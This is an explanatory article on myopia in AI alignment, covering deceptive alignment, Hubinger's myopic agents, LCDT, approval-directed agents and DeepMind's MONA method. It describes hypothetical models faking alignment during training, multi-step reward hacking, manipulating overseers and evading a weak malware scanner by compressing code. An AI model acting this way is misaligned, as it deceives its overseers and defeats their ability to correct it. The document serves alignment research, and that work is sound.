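# Myopic AI agents, myopic training and MONA

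## What myopia means in AI alignment, and why it might prevent deception

In AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, a myopic system is one that chooses its present action without regard to its later consequences. Since 2019, a number of alignment researchers have argued that myopic systems would be safer than far-sighted ones, mainly because myopia might prevent deception. Misleading a supervisor usually means giving up something now for a later benefit, so a system that gives later benefits no weight has nothing to gain from it. Similar reasoning applies to cheating on a task when the cheating takes several steps to set up.

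### How training passes credit backwards

The word "myopia" comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a training method in which a system, the agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that earned more. An episode is one complete run of a task, made up of one or more steps. In chess, a game is an episode and each move is a step.

Reward often comes late. A chess program may earn nothing until checkmate, and the training then has to work out which of forty earlier moves deserve the credit. A common method is to estimate, for each position, how much reward still lies ahead. The position just before checkmate acquires a high estimate first, then the positions that lead to it, and over many games the credit works its way back toward the opening. Ordinary RL therefore judges an action by its own reward plus all the rewards that follow in the episode.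 Later rewards usually count for less, shrinking by a factor γ (the discount rate, between 0 and 1) for each step of delay:

value of an action = reward now + γ × (reward one step later) + γ² × (reward two steps later) + …

Suppose one action earns 1 point now and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing now and 10 points on the next step. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, the first is worth 1 and the second 9, so training reinforces the second. With γ at zero, only the immediate reward counts, so the values become 1 and 0 and training reinforces the first. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, follow ordinary textbook usage in calling an agent with a discount rate of zero "myopic". In the alignment literature, myopic training is training of this kind, where the feedback for an action reinforces only that action, so an action gets no credit for later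 rewards. The optimisation horizon, meaning the number of steps ahead whose rewards influence what training reinforces now, is zero.

RL can discover long plans, including plans nobody would endorse, because it credits earlier actions for later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject on understanding it. A chatbot that flatters its users because they rate flattery highly does this in a single reply. Other hacks take several steps, in which an early action that earns little and looks innocent makes a later cheat possible. Ordinary RL reinforces the early action too, because it credits that action for the later reward. A discount rate of zero removes this credit, and the paper's training method, also called MONA, is based on this fact.

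### Why deception needs a future

Deceptive alignment is a more worrying possibility than a hack. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue different goals later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the paper that introduced the term, illustrates it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The training is meant to send the robot to corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can modify the robot only after each of the first two of five episodes. If the robot heads for B in the first episode, training rewrites its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, its objective stays the same and it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that knows all this therefore pretends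 to have the intended objective during the first two episodes, because it can then reach B three times instead of once.

The calculation works only because the robot counts future episodes. The paper states this condition as an objective that extends across parameter updates, the moments when training changes the system. If the robot has the same wrong objective but counts only the current episode, going to B scores 1 and going to A scores 0. It therefore openly goes to B straight away, and training corrects it.

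The central argument for myopia is that a myopic agent has no motive to deceive. Deception means accepting less now in exchange for more later, and a myopic agent, in the words of *Open Problems with Myopia*, "would never sacrifice utility now for utility later". The short-sighted robot is no better aligned than the far-sighted one, but its fault shows up during training, while someone can still fix it.

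How myopic an agent must be depends on the danger. In the grid, it only needs to be indifferent to later episodes, because the updates happen between episodes. Preventing a hack that takes several steps within one episode requires the agent to be indifferent even to the next step.

The argument also concerns the robot's objective, which a training procedure does not settle. The argument needs myopic cognition, meaning that the trained system does not choose actions for the sake of their later consequences. A system can be trained myopically without having this property. For example, training that scores a language model on one word at a time is myopic, yet Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained this way write coherent paragraphs, so their behaviour is already coordinated over many steps. Suppose such a model also acquired an aim concerning the world after its release. It would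 predict each word as well as it could, since poor predictions would lead training to alter it, and its scores would match those of a model with no such aim. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) allows that a system may answer myopically on the training data while holding less myopic values inside.

### Hubinger's search for a property that an overseer can check

Myopia seems to have entered the alignment debate as a remedy for deception in August 2019, with *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, a short Alignment Forum post by alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger started from the problem of certifying that a model will never do anything terrible. To do this, an overseer, the person or system that supplies the feedback in training, needs a definition of "acceptable" to check the model against.

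Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had already proposed two conditions for such a definition. We should be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make an already hard task much harder. Many definitions could pass both, so Hubinger added two of his own. Without great difficulty, training must be able to find an acceptable model, and an overseer with AI assistance must be able to verify that it is acceptable. Unlike Christiano's second condition, which concerns how hard it is to choose an acceptable action, Hubinger's concern how hard it is to produce and recognise an acceptable model. Under all four conditions, the task is to find the property that is easiest to train for and verify, such that every model that has it and performs well is safe.

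He wanted a mechanistic property, one that an overseer can see in the model's internal workings, so that it could be verified. A behavioural property, such as "never misleads its user", is a claim about every possible input, and confirming it by testing would mean trying them all. Deception makes this harder, since a deceptive model is one that passes the tests. Inspection could in principle catch what testing misses. In 2019, however, *Risks from Learned Optimization* judged that methods for selecting models by their internal structure were still out of reach, mainly because the tools for reading that structure were too weak.

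The first candidate came from Christiano, who thought that "act-based" agents would be corrigible. In the broad sense used in *Corrigibility* (2017), a corrigible agent helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control. An act-based agent serves its user's short-term preferences, including preferences about the agent itself. When the user presses the off button, it shuts down because the user wants it to, so its compliance doesn't depend on carefully balanced incentives. Short-term preferences can still take long-term consequences into account. For example, a chess player who wants to win has a short-term preference for the best next move, which depends on how the rest of the game could go.

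Christiano argued for act-based agents because they tolerate small errors. An agent meant to share its user's long-term values, and which accepts correction only as a means to them, becomes an adversary if its values differ even slightly from the user's. But an act-based agent with a slightly wrong picture of its user's preferences can still tell that the user would like the picture improved. Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that if designers get the agent approximately right, it will help them correct the remaining errors. He expected the relevant preferences to be easy to learn, because an agent doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they dislike being lied to.

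Hubinger liked the property but did not see how an overseer could check for it, since it was unclear what a short-term preference would look like inside a network. In the comments, Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these debates, asked him to define the term and explain how a model could learn short-term preferences separately from long-term ones. Dai also doubted that an AI limited to a human's understanding of what is useful in the short term could compete with AIs that understood it better. When asked a related question about what act-based corrigibility was, Hubinger replied that there was not yet a definition he would be happy with.

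Hubinger's second candidate was indifference, meaning that an agent does not mind whether people modify it or shut it down. He could describe a mechanism for this one. He assumed that a capable model contains a world model, which represents how things are and what actions lead to, and a search for actions that score well on some objective. Indifference is then a barrier in the world model that the search does not optimise through. The agent may represent the off switch accurately without treating its state as something to influence. He called the barrier a stop gradient, after a device in deep learning that lets a number pass forward through a calculation but prevents training from adjusting whatever produced it.

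He argued that such barriers may be common, though they sound contrived. Any agent with preferences about the world has a reason to keep its beliefs accurate. It does this by changing its beliefs to fit the world rather than changing the world to fit its beliefs, even though either would make them equally accurate.

On this view, a myopic agent considers how best to answer the current question and does not optimise over anything beyond that answer. It has nothing to gain from cooperating now and defecting later, so one of the conditions for deceptive alignment fails.

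Hubinger did not think myopia was sufficient for safety, and proposed combining it with a safe training task and adversarial training. The training task must be safe for a model to pursue wholeheartedly. His example was training a model to imitate a human who can consult that same model. A perfect imitation would produce what Christiano calls HCH, an idealised question-answerer made of a human who can consult copies of the same human, who can consult further copies, and so on. Adversarial training, which searches for situations where the model fails, would deal with ordinary mistakes in what the model had learned to pursue, and checking for myopia would deal with deception. Hubinger acknowledged that a model indifferent to modification might, while searching for a good policy, find and adopt one that is not indifferent. He suggested that the overseer could check that the model requires every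 such policy to keep the same barrier.

Two commenters thought myopia had "the wrong shape". Alex Turner traced deception to the advantage of gaining power before defecting. He preferred to penalise an agent directly for becoming more able to achieve its objective, which he expected to reduce capability less. Demski pointed out that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it during the other half. This objection applies to any myopia defined by a length of time. It is weaker against myopia defined by a barrier around a question, provided the barrier holds.

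On capability, Hubinger replied that myopia helps with imitation. A far-sighted model tasked with predicting a human who consults it could give a blank answer, so that the human learns nothing from it and is easier to predict in future without its help. A myopic model would give its best imitation. He also warned that without a way to verify myopia, a competitive model might be "deceptively myopic", acting like a short-sighted system to serve long-term goals.

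### Demski's partial agency

Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, generalised the idea in the following months. *Partial Agency* describes agents that optimise through some channels of influence and ignore others, with myopia and Hubinger's one-way beliefs as two instances. He suspected that learning produces such agents by default. Suppose a network could do slightly worse on one question to make the next much easier. In supervised learning, which compares each answer with a correct one, the gain on the second question reinforces whatever parts of the network answered it well. The parts that worsened the first answer are only penalised, so the strategy tends to disappear. Demski called these "very rough intuitions" and noted that they do not rule out a far-sighted optimiser forming inside the network.

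The concept proved harder to define. Demski's *Defining Myopia* (2019) describes myopia by how much weight each decision gives to each reward. Under "absolute" myopia, a decision gives full weight to its own reward and none to any other, while under episodic myopia it gives weight to every reward in the same episode. But an absolutely myopic forecaster could still manipulate the world. If several forecasts would each make themselves come true, it could choose the one that scores best, and its reward would come from that same forecast. Demski then tried defining myopia as the refusal of certain Pareto improvements, which are changes that would raise some rewards and lower none. This could cover the forecaster, but it describes a myopic agent only by what it fails to do. When a reader complained that they still didn't know what the word meant, Demski replied that he was using it as a "focusing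 object" and considered any definition, including his own, too hasty.

In a comment on the same post, Hubinger went further than absolute myopia and asked for an objective that concerns only the agent's output and disregards what the output causes. Demski saw a problem with this too, because any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs by scoring each output by the expected value of its consequences. Hubinger agreed and restated the requirement as a function of the output "that doesn't go through the consequences of said output".

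## Arguments about agents that care only about the present step

An agent with myopic cognition might still deceive its overseers, even though it never weighs a later benefit against a present one. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Hubinger show this with an imaginary button that earns the agent 1 point in the current episode but loses it 10 in the next. Not pressing the button gives up a present gain for a larger later one, as deception does. An agent that counts only the current episode should therefore press the button, and anyone hoping that myopia rules out deception needs an agent that reliably presses it.

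### Why a myopic agent might not press

Suppose the agents in successive episodes all reason alike and know it. Each can then expect its predecessor to have made the same decision it is about to make. If an agent presses, it gains 1, but its predecessor probably pressed too, so it also loses 10 and ends up with −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it ends up with 0. Refraining is therefore better by 9 points within the current episode, and the agents behave as if they cared about the future even though none of them does. Decision theorists call this kind of tacit cooperation between like-minded agents superrationality.

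Whether an agent accepts the argument depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to turn beliefs and goals into choices. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what its action causes. A CDT agent presses, because its choice can't change what the previous agent did. Updateless and functional decision theory treat a choice as the output of reasoning that similar agents share, so agents using them would not press.

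CDT gives no protection if the agent doesn't know which time step it is at. In a variant of the example, pressing still earns 1 point but takes 10 from every agent at a step later than 1,000. If the agent assigns probability p to being at one of those late steps, pressing is worth 1 − 10p on average, which is negative when p is above 0.1. An agent that thinks it has a 20% chance of being at a late step therefore expects to lose a point by pressing, and refrains for its own immediate benefit. An AI system could similarly be unsure whether it is still in training or already deployed. It might then behave deceptively in training because doing so would benefit it if it were already deployed.

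Xu and Hubinger compare this to a veil of ignorance, which leads selfish people to choose fair rules because they don't know whose position they will occupy. They illustrate it with two myopic players, Alice and Bob, who each get 1 point if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. If there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their moves, each player's expected score is 0.5 when exactly one of them chooses to defect. Each then does better by choosing to cooperate, expecting 1 instead of 0.5 if the other chooses to cooperate, and 0.5 instead of −1 if the other chooses to defect.

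In another of their examples, one button ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point, while a second takes 1 point from the agent and gives the previous episode's agent 10. The agent might press the second button, despite losing a point, if it suspects that it exists only in a simulation its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist. Deferring to the predecessor would then improve its chances of being allowed to exist. By similar reasoning, a deployed system might keep serving the values of its earlier versions.

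Training might remove some of these tendencies. A later commenter on the post argued that policy-gradient RL, which adjusts a model according to how its individual actions scored, rewards reward-seeking agents for defecting in such deals if training includes suitable situations. Selection among populations of models could favour collusion instead. The commenter was more worried about agents that are unsure where they are, because this doubt would probably lead to behaviour that training rewards, so training would put little or no pressure against it.

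### Harm within the horizon

A perfectly myopic agent can also have a bad goal, such as not pressing the button. Any sequence of actions serves some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger's more realistic example is an agent whose goal at each step is to do well under the training process itself. Such an agent would perform well in training and still be unsafe. They thought training was unlikely to produce it, because its goal seems more complicated than most goals designers train for, and because they saw no series of small changes leading to it that would each improve performance.

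A short horizon also does not rule out harmful plans that succeed within it. Demski raised this objection in a comment on Hubinger's 2019 post, asking how short the horizon would have to be to exclude every such plan. His example, a system that seizes the world's resources in half a second, assumes extraordinary speed, but the problem does not depend on it. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent seeking only its overseer's immediate approval has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry.

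Demski thought designers should usually try to make a system want the right things, rather than warp its goals to remove its motive for causing trouble. He compared this warping to locking an AI in a box, because in both cases designers have to anticipate how a system cleverer than they are will approach an obstacle. He also suspected that the good solutions would correspond to accurate beliefs about the agent's situation, but the most detailed proposal for a myopic agent relies on a false belief.

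### LCDT, or the agent that thinks it cannot influence anyone

Xu and Hubinger traced most of the button problems to agents being "too smart", and suggested looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent using one would defect against its own copies, cheat on deals with agents at other times, never doubt where it is, and never turn itself into a cleverer kind of agent. Causal decision theory (CDT) comes close but fails the last condition, because it does worse than its rivals on many problems and so a CDT agent has reason to replace it. A commenter thought the condition about location was too weak, because an agent could be quite certain that it was living in a simulation.

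In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Hubinger proposed lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), which restricts whom the agent thinks it can affect but leaves open how far ahead it looks. They rejected time limits because nobody knows how to set one that is short enough to prevent deception but long enough for the agent to be useful. Based on an experiment by David Krueger and colleagues, they also thought a discount rate of zero was not enough.

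An LCDT agent starts with a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and labels mark agents' decisions. A CDT agent would trace the arrows from each possible action to its results and choose the action with the best results. The LCDT agent first finds every path from its own choice to another agent's decision and removes the last arrow in the path. It does the same for its own future decisions. To predict the decisions it has cut off, it assumes that they respond to a fixed prior expectation of its behaviour, whatever it actually does. It then chooses as a CDT agent would, using the altered diagram. The agent makes these cuts only when choosing, so it can still learn an accurate model in which its actions affect people.

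Shimi and Hubinger tested the theory on a simple model of deception. An agent goes through some training steps, which an overseer watches, and then some deployment steps, which nobody watches. It can't tell which step it is at. If it cooperates, it moves on to the next step and forgets where it was. Defecting in training gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while defecting in deployment gives a reward of 4. An agent that cooperates at every step gets 0. The worrying case is an agent that cooperates until training is over and then defects.

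With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability q expects q + 4q(1 − q) points. This peaks at about 1.56 when q is 5/8, compared with 1 for always defecting. The best policy therefore cooperates some of the time, which gives the agent a chance of reaching deployment. People disagree about how a CDT agent should reason here. Shimi and Hubinger say it defects with probability one third, which is the usual answer to a puzzle with the same structure but different payoffs. With either probability, the agent sometimes passes training and defects later.

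An LCDT agent always defects. In training, its action has an effect only through the overseer, who is an agent, so it thinks that nothing it does there matters. In deployment, its action doesn't have to go through another agent to have an effect, and defecting gives it a payoff of 4. Since it can't tell training from deployment, and expects defection to have no effect in training, it defects in both, and the overseer sees it defect at the first step. The agent behaves no better than before, but developers can now trust what they observe. Hubinger explained in the comments that the aim is an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training, so that developers can keep correcting it until it behaves well in training.

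Weakening the rule even slightly brings deception back. Shimi and Hubinger considered a version in which the agent can reason through one other decision before the cuts begin. This agent no longer defects every time, because it again considers how the overseer will react.

### Costs and objections

The most obvious drawback is that an LCDT agent has no reason even to ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't believe that asking will change what the person does. For the same reason, if a human supplies its reward directly, it regards every action as equally good. One commenter noted that an LCDT agent could do better where a sensor supplies the reward and people are only bystanders, because it could then respond to its reward while having less incentive to manipulate the people around it.

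The theory also depends on labelling agents correctly. If the model represents a person as a collection of neurons, none of which is an agent, the cuts no longer apply and the AI can deceive that person. A commenter imagined the AI reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but that certain inputs to a biological neural network happened to have useful results. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that large language models would learn a concept of agency from human writing. They also hoped that the models would imitate people's habit of seeing agents everywhere and so err towards labelling things as agents, but neither hope provides a method for getting the labels right.

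LCDT also does not rule out long plans that involve no other agent. The agent could start building a paperclip factory if it already expected its future self to continue the work. Making the agent expect to do nothing after the current moment could prevent this, but a commenter objected that it would then have no reason to gather information or think a problem through in stages. Another commenter thought "myopia" was a misleading name for an agent that still plans for the future, and the reply suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead.

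An agent can also mislead people without influencing their decisions. Suppose it predicts which of two buttons someone will press and swaps the wires beforehand. The person presses the same button but gets a different result. The commenter who raised this case expected an overseer to catch many such tricks, since the agent would have no reason to hide them, but warned that after repeated corrections the tricks the overseer had missed would remain. Shimi and Hubinger's side replied that LCDT was meant only to expose bad incentives during training, and that correcting them was a separate, unsolved problem. The commenter largely accepted this, but added that the agent would have no reason to reveal the rewiring either. This matters because LCDT is meant to make behaviour in training trustworthy, and an overseer may still miss tricks that the agent makes no effort to hide.

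Joe Collman, another commenter, argued that the altered model contradicts itself. Suppose an LCDT agent is deciding whether to burn a kite that someone is flying. Burning it would take away the person's option of steering it, but the agent must assume that its action doesn't affect the person's decision. It therefore expects the kite to be gone and the person to keep flying it. Hubinger accepted this because the contradiction arises only at the moment of choice and doesn't interfere with learning. Collman thought it would make the agent reckless. The agent might delete itself to free disk space, assuming its future self would carry on anyway, or do great harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that it would do these things in training too, where developers could see and correct them. Collman agreed that LCDT would prevent deception, but didn't see how developers would find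 an LCDT agent that consistently behaved well.

An LCDT agent could also be manipulated if it is unsure whether it is in a simulation. A hostile agent could simulate a thousand copies of the LCDT agent and reward them for taking a particular action. If the LCDT agent thought it might be one of the copies, it would have a reason to take that action. Cutting the causal links to other agents would not help, because the reward could come from a simple program that nobody would label an agent.

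### The dispute over imitating HCH

Shimi and Hubinger mainly defended LCDT's usefulness by arguing that an LCDT agent need not influence anyone. It could work as a simulator, predicting what another system would do and outputting the prediction. Hubinger (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, built a wider plan on the same idea ("prosaic" means using current machine learning methods). Researchers would first describe a natural class of agents that are capable but never deceptive, then find a way to check whether a model belongs to it. They would guide a model into the class early in training, before it could deceive anyone, and keep it there. Ordinary testing could then reveal its remaining faults, because the model would not be hiding them. His best guess for the class was myopic agents, such as a model that myopically imitates HCH, an idealised human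 who can consult copies of themselves.

Hubinger expected the checking to be the hardest part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose pessimism about alignment had prompted the post, thought the plan would fail at the first step. In his view, an AI that changed the world's prospects would have to do something like design a nanosystem, a molecular-scale machine whose effects unfold over hours and days. He considered this work far-sighted whatever carries it out, just as transistors can solve a far-sighted problem without containing a model of the future.

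In reply, Hubinger distinguished what a model reasons about from what its objective concerns. A model imitating HCH may have to think hard about distant consequences, because HCH would, but only to work out which output HCH would give. Its objective concerns only that output. The commenter TekhneMakre read Yudkowsky as proposing a kind of conservation law, under which a plan that reliably achieves far-reaching effects must come from reasoning about those effects. Yudkowsky endorsed this reading, and Hubinger said he agreed with it too.

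The commenter johnswentworth described the disagreement between Hubinger and Yudkowsky as being about whether a myopic solver can solve a problem that requires planning far ahead. Hubinger thought it could. Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to answer that the far-sightedness had just moved into HCH, which would then be either the dangerous part or, more realistically, the part that was not capable enough. Hubinger conceded that HCH was probably too weak and suggested stronger targets, such as outputting the hypothesis that scores best when HCH's judgement of its prior plausibility is multiplied by how well it fits the data.

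Another commenter, dxu, trying to represent Yudkowsky's view, asked whether any sufficiently powerful objective is non-myopic. On this view, planning and deception both come from reasoning about how to reach goals. An imitation good enough to reproduce the planning would also reproduce any deception, and a filter that removed only the deception would be as complicated as the whole alignment problem. Hubinger agreed that a model imitating a deceiver would deceive, and said the solution was to imitate something that doesn't. Running HCH directly would be too inefficient, so the model has to find its answers another way. When dxu asked in what sense such a model was still myopic, Hubinger replied that it was non-deceptive, "which is the only sense that we actually care about".

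That reply makes the argument circular. If "myopic" means "non-deceptive", myopic agents are honest by definition, and an overseer learns nothing about what to look for. Hubinger's other definition, an objective concerned only with the agent's output, avoids this problem. None of the critics in the thread described how a model with exactly that objective would deceive anyone while imitating an honest system. Their case for doubting that anyone could obtain such a model was stronger.

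Edouard Harris, another participant, compared the plan to copying a trustworthy person called Bob into software and running the copy very fast. Yudkowsky answered that the copies would be imperfect and, given enough work to do, would kill everyone. Hubinger agreed that a model that only behaved like Bob would be unsafe to scale up. He wanted a model whose actual goal was to imitate what many cooperating Bobs would do. TekhneMakre thought such a goal extremely unnatural, because a model that can plan well enough to imitate a planner is already close to one that plans for its own goals.

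Hubinger cited LCDT as evidence that an imitator of this kind is possible, but Collman doubted that an LCDT agent could imitate HCH. HCH consists of people, and an accurate simulation of people would seem to contain agents. An LCDT agent would assume that it could not affect those parts of its own computation, so it could not reason properly about adjusting them. In the earlier discussion, Hubinger had called this a real concern. He hoped that the model could simulate agents without creating any, but said that this might be impossible to do efficiently. In November, Collman still expected LCDT to be "too broken to do anything useful". Hubinger doubted that the final solution would look much like LCDT, because specifying what counts as an agent adds so much complexity.

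Richard Ngo, who had also criticised myopic training, asked why a model trained to imitate HCH would not acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to plan for them anyway. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with the wrong goal. His plan relied on checking the model's goal during training, perhaps with transparency tools that did not yet exist.

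## Arguments about training on immediate approval, and how MONA works

Hubinger's plan relied on checking a model's goal. In another approach, an overseer judges each action when the system takes it, and training reinforces the action based on that judgement alone.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Paul Christiano described the kind of agent this might produce. His agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour, as opposed to goal-directed behaviour, where an agent picks whatever best achieves its goal. In chess, Arthur would make the moves that Hugh thinks are good instead of the moves that win, so he would play only as well as the weaker player of Arthur and Hugh.

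Christiano accepted this limit because he expected approval-directed agents, like act-based ones, to tolerate small errors. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves half-heartedly and Hugh soon notices. Hugh can also start with a simple agent and improve both the agent and the oversight in small steps that he approves of, without having to evaluate the entire future of the world.

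Hugh's ratings have to express how bad a mistake would be, as well as which action is best. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it expects Hugh to know whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always rates the best option 1 and every other option 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across.

One reader objected that a thorough search for highly rated actions would eventually find a plan whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving it. The reply was that this could happen if Hugh rated whole sequences of actions. If he rates one action at a time, the search only looks for single actions that win his approval, and ideally Hugh is smarter than whatever process proposes them.

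Approval-direction describes how an agent chooses its actions, so it concerns cognition. The natural way to train an approval-directed agent is to reward each action with the overseer's approval and pass no credit back from later steps. Whether this training has any advantage over ordinary RL is a separate question.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes RL much harder without making it clearly safer. With a discount rate of zero, the feedback for an action has to include an estimate of everything useful the action will lead to, so the overseer must foresee every mechanism the agent is supposed to learn. In ordinary RL, the overseer only has to recognise a good outcome, and training identifies which actions led to it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, could learn from a simple rule about who had won. Ngo thought that if its designers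 had needed to understand the advantages of each move first, developing it would have taken years or decades longer.

The same problem arises when an agent sends an email. In ordinary RL, the overseer can wait until the response shows how good the email was, then reward or penalise the agent. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email before anyone has answered it. Ngo considered a compromise, "semi-myopia", in which the overseer watches the whole episode before rating each action separately. This gives the overseer more information but brings back an incentive to manipulate. If a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking the final state is very good, all of those actions receive higher approval, much as they would receive credit in ordinary RL.

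Ngo conceded that plans lasting years require foresight under any method, because nobody can wait that long to give feedback. He also said that myopic training would look more competitive if assigning credit over long periods turned out to be a major bottleneck for RL.

His next argument was that myopic training does not inherently prevent long-term planning. Let M(s, a) be the approval that an overseer gives to action a in state s. For any such approval function, there is a reward function R that makes ordinary RL prefer the same actions:

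R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is the highest approval for any action a′ available there. The formula takes the approval for an action and subtracts the amount that ordinary RL will add back from the next step.

Suppose γ is 0.9. Action a has an approval of 0.9 and leads to a state where the best action has an approval of 1, so its reward is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Action b has an approval of 0.5 and ends the task, so there is nothing to subtract and its reward is 0.5. Myopic training compares the approvals, 0.9 and 0.5, and reinforces action a. Ordinary RL adds 0.9 × 1 from the next step to action a's immediate reward of 0, for a total of 0.9. Action b's total is 0.5, so ordinary RL also favors action a.

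Both methods favour the same actions, so the same kinds of thinking work well under both. If planning helps an ordinary agent reach valuable states, it also helps a myopically trained agent work out which actions the overseer will approve of, because the approval depends on those states. One commenter replied that the conversion shows less than it seems to, because a rule that scores actions at random also converts into a reward function, yet nobody would expect an agent following that rule to seek power. Any argument about the dangers of training on approval therefore has to address how the overseer decides what to approve.

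The conversion also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its training. If the agent could raise its own reward at certain steps, ordinary RL would teach it to seek out those steps, while myopic training would not. Ngo accepted this difference but doubted that it matters in practice. He argued that modifying the training code is too difficult for an agent to discover by accident, so an agent that managed it would already have intended to tamper, and designers need to prevent that intention.

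An agent could more easily discover by accident how to manipulate people. Ngo imagined an agent that writes bestselling novels but may output only one paragraph at a time, so that it can't manipulate anyone in a single step. It plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and so reads the propaganda. If this makes the overseer approve of the first paragraph slightly more, training reinforces making manipulative plans. The overseer can't note that propaganda is coming and ignore its contents, because they might help the book sell.

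Ngo thought it unlikely that the overseer could predict well enough to judge the novel but not well enough to recreate the propaganda, because engineering generally depends on finer details than persuasion does. An overseer training an agent to build a rocket would have to know, months in advance, which nuts and bolts the rocket would need. He concluded that supervision good enough to train a competitive agent is also good enough to expose the overseer to manipulation. The argument is much weaker if the developer will accept a less capable agent.

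### Replies from Shah and Hubinger

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted that approval is harder to provide than reward. But he defended myopic training by arguing that small errors in approval are much less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small errors in reward. Most simple rewards make it useful for an agent to gain resources and avoid shutdown, while approval encourages these behaviors only if the overseer thinks they are right. Shah's example was an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to go in circles for points. A person judging each action would not have approved of this.

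Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of whatever seems likely to produce more berries, the agent will learn to acquire power, since power helps it get berries. Shah replied that the overseer would see the agent trying to take over the world and disapprove. Ngo thought that an overseer who could notice the attempt could equally well penalise it through the reward.

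They disagreed mainly over whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo thought that people naturally think in terms of outcomes, and that with novel strategies nobody yet knows which actions are valuable. Shah answered that people mostly follow learned habits and heuristics. For example, most people reject killing one person to use their organs to save five others, and he doubted that they do so by predicting and rating outcomes.

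When Ngo asked how anyone could train an agent to a superhuman level at a task like Go without looking at outcomes, Shah suggested making the overseer more capable than the agent. In amplification, AI systems help the overseer, and in debate, a second AI argues against the first in front of a judge. An agent could then surpass humans without surpassing its overseer. Amplification was also part of Christiano's plan for building approval-directed agents, although the 2026 forum post *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* treats the idea of such agents and the method of training them as separate foundations of his work.

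Abram Demski thought myopic training should be defined by Shah's claim about errors, since Ngo had shown that one can easily convert between the two kinds of feedback. On this view, training is usefully myopic if small errors in the feedback don't grow into large errors in the outcome. Such training could tolerate independent mistakes in an overseer's answers to different questions, but not a wrong conclusion about human values that influenced many other answers.

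Hubinger cared more about myopic cognition and thought non-myopic training might well produce it. He also pointed out that the novel-writing argument doesn't apply to a model trained to imitate its overseer. Training scores such a model by how closely its output matches what the overseer would have produced, so nobody has to evaluate the output's consequences. Ngo accepted this but did not expect imitation to compete with other methods.

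Shah, Ngo and Demski agreed that myopic cognition would be valuable but that myopic training was unlikely to produce it. Shah suggested that this might be where they differed from Hubinger, who replied that the kind of imitation he wanted needed myopic training anyway. Shah did not count on myopic cognition, so his defence depends on which behaviour the training reinforces. MONA relies on the same defence.

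### How MONA works

Google DeepMind published MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, in January 2025, and Farquhar and colleagues presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, that July. It trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but its foresight has to come from the overseer.

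Suppose an early step lets the agent cheat for 10 points later. The overseer sees little use in this setup step and gives it an approval of 0.1, while an ordinary useful step gets 0.5. Neither step earns any immediate reward. Ordinary RL credits the setup step with the later 10 points and reinforces it. MONA ignores those points when it scores the setup step, so it compares only the approvals and reinforces the useful step. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the cheat, as long as the overseer sees no particular reason for the setup step.

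Farquhar and colleagues describe a more realistic case in which an agent meant to earn money discovers ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A basic scanner detects the malicious code in the agent's emails. If developers use the scanner as a training signal in ordinary RL, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval, even if the overseer has never thought about compression. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

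Rating individual steps is not enough to get this benefit. Process supervision, an existing method, also rates each step, but developers often combine it with ordinary RL, which passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent then learns a process that looks good and also achieves a high final reward, possibly by cheating. MONA rates each step and also stops later rewards from being passed back to earlier ones.

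The paper states the resulting change in incentives as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards its objective. In ordinary RL, an action affects the immediate state, which affects the next state, and so on until the end of the episode. All the rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control all these states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two rewards and the immediate state, but no later state or reward.

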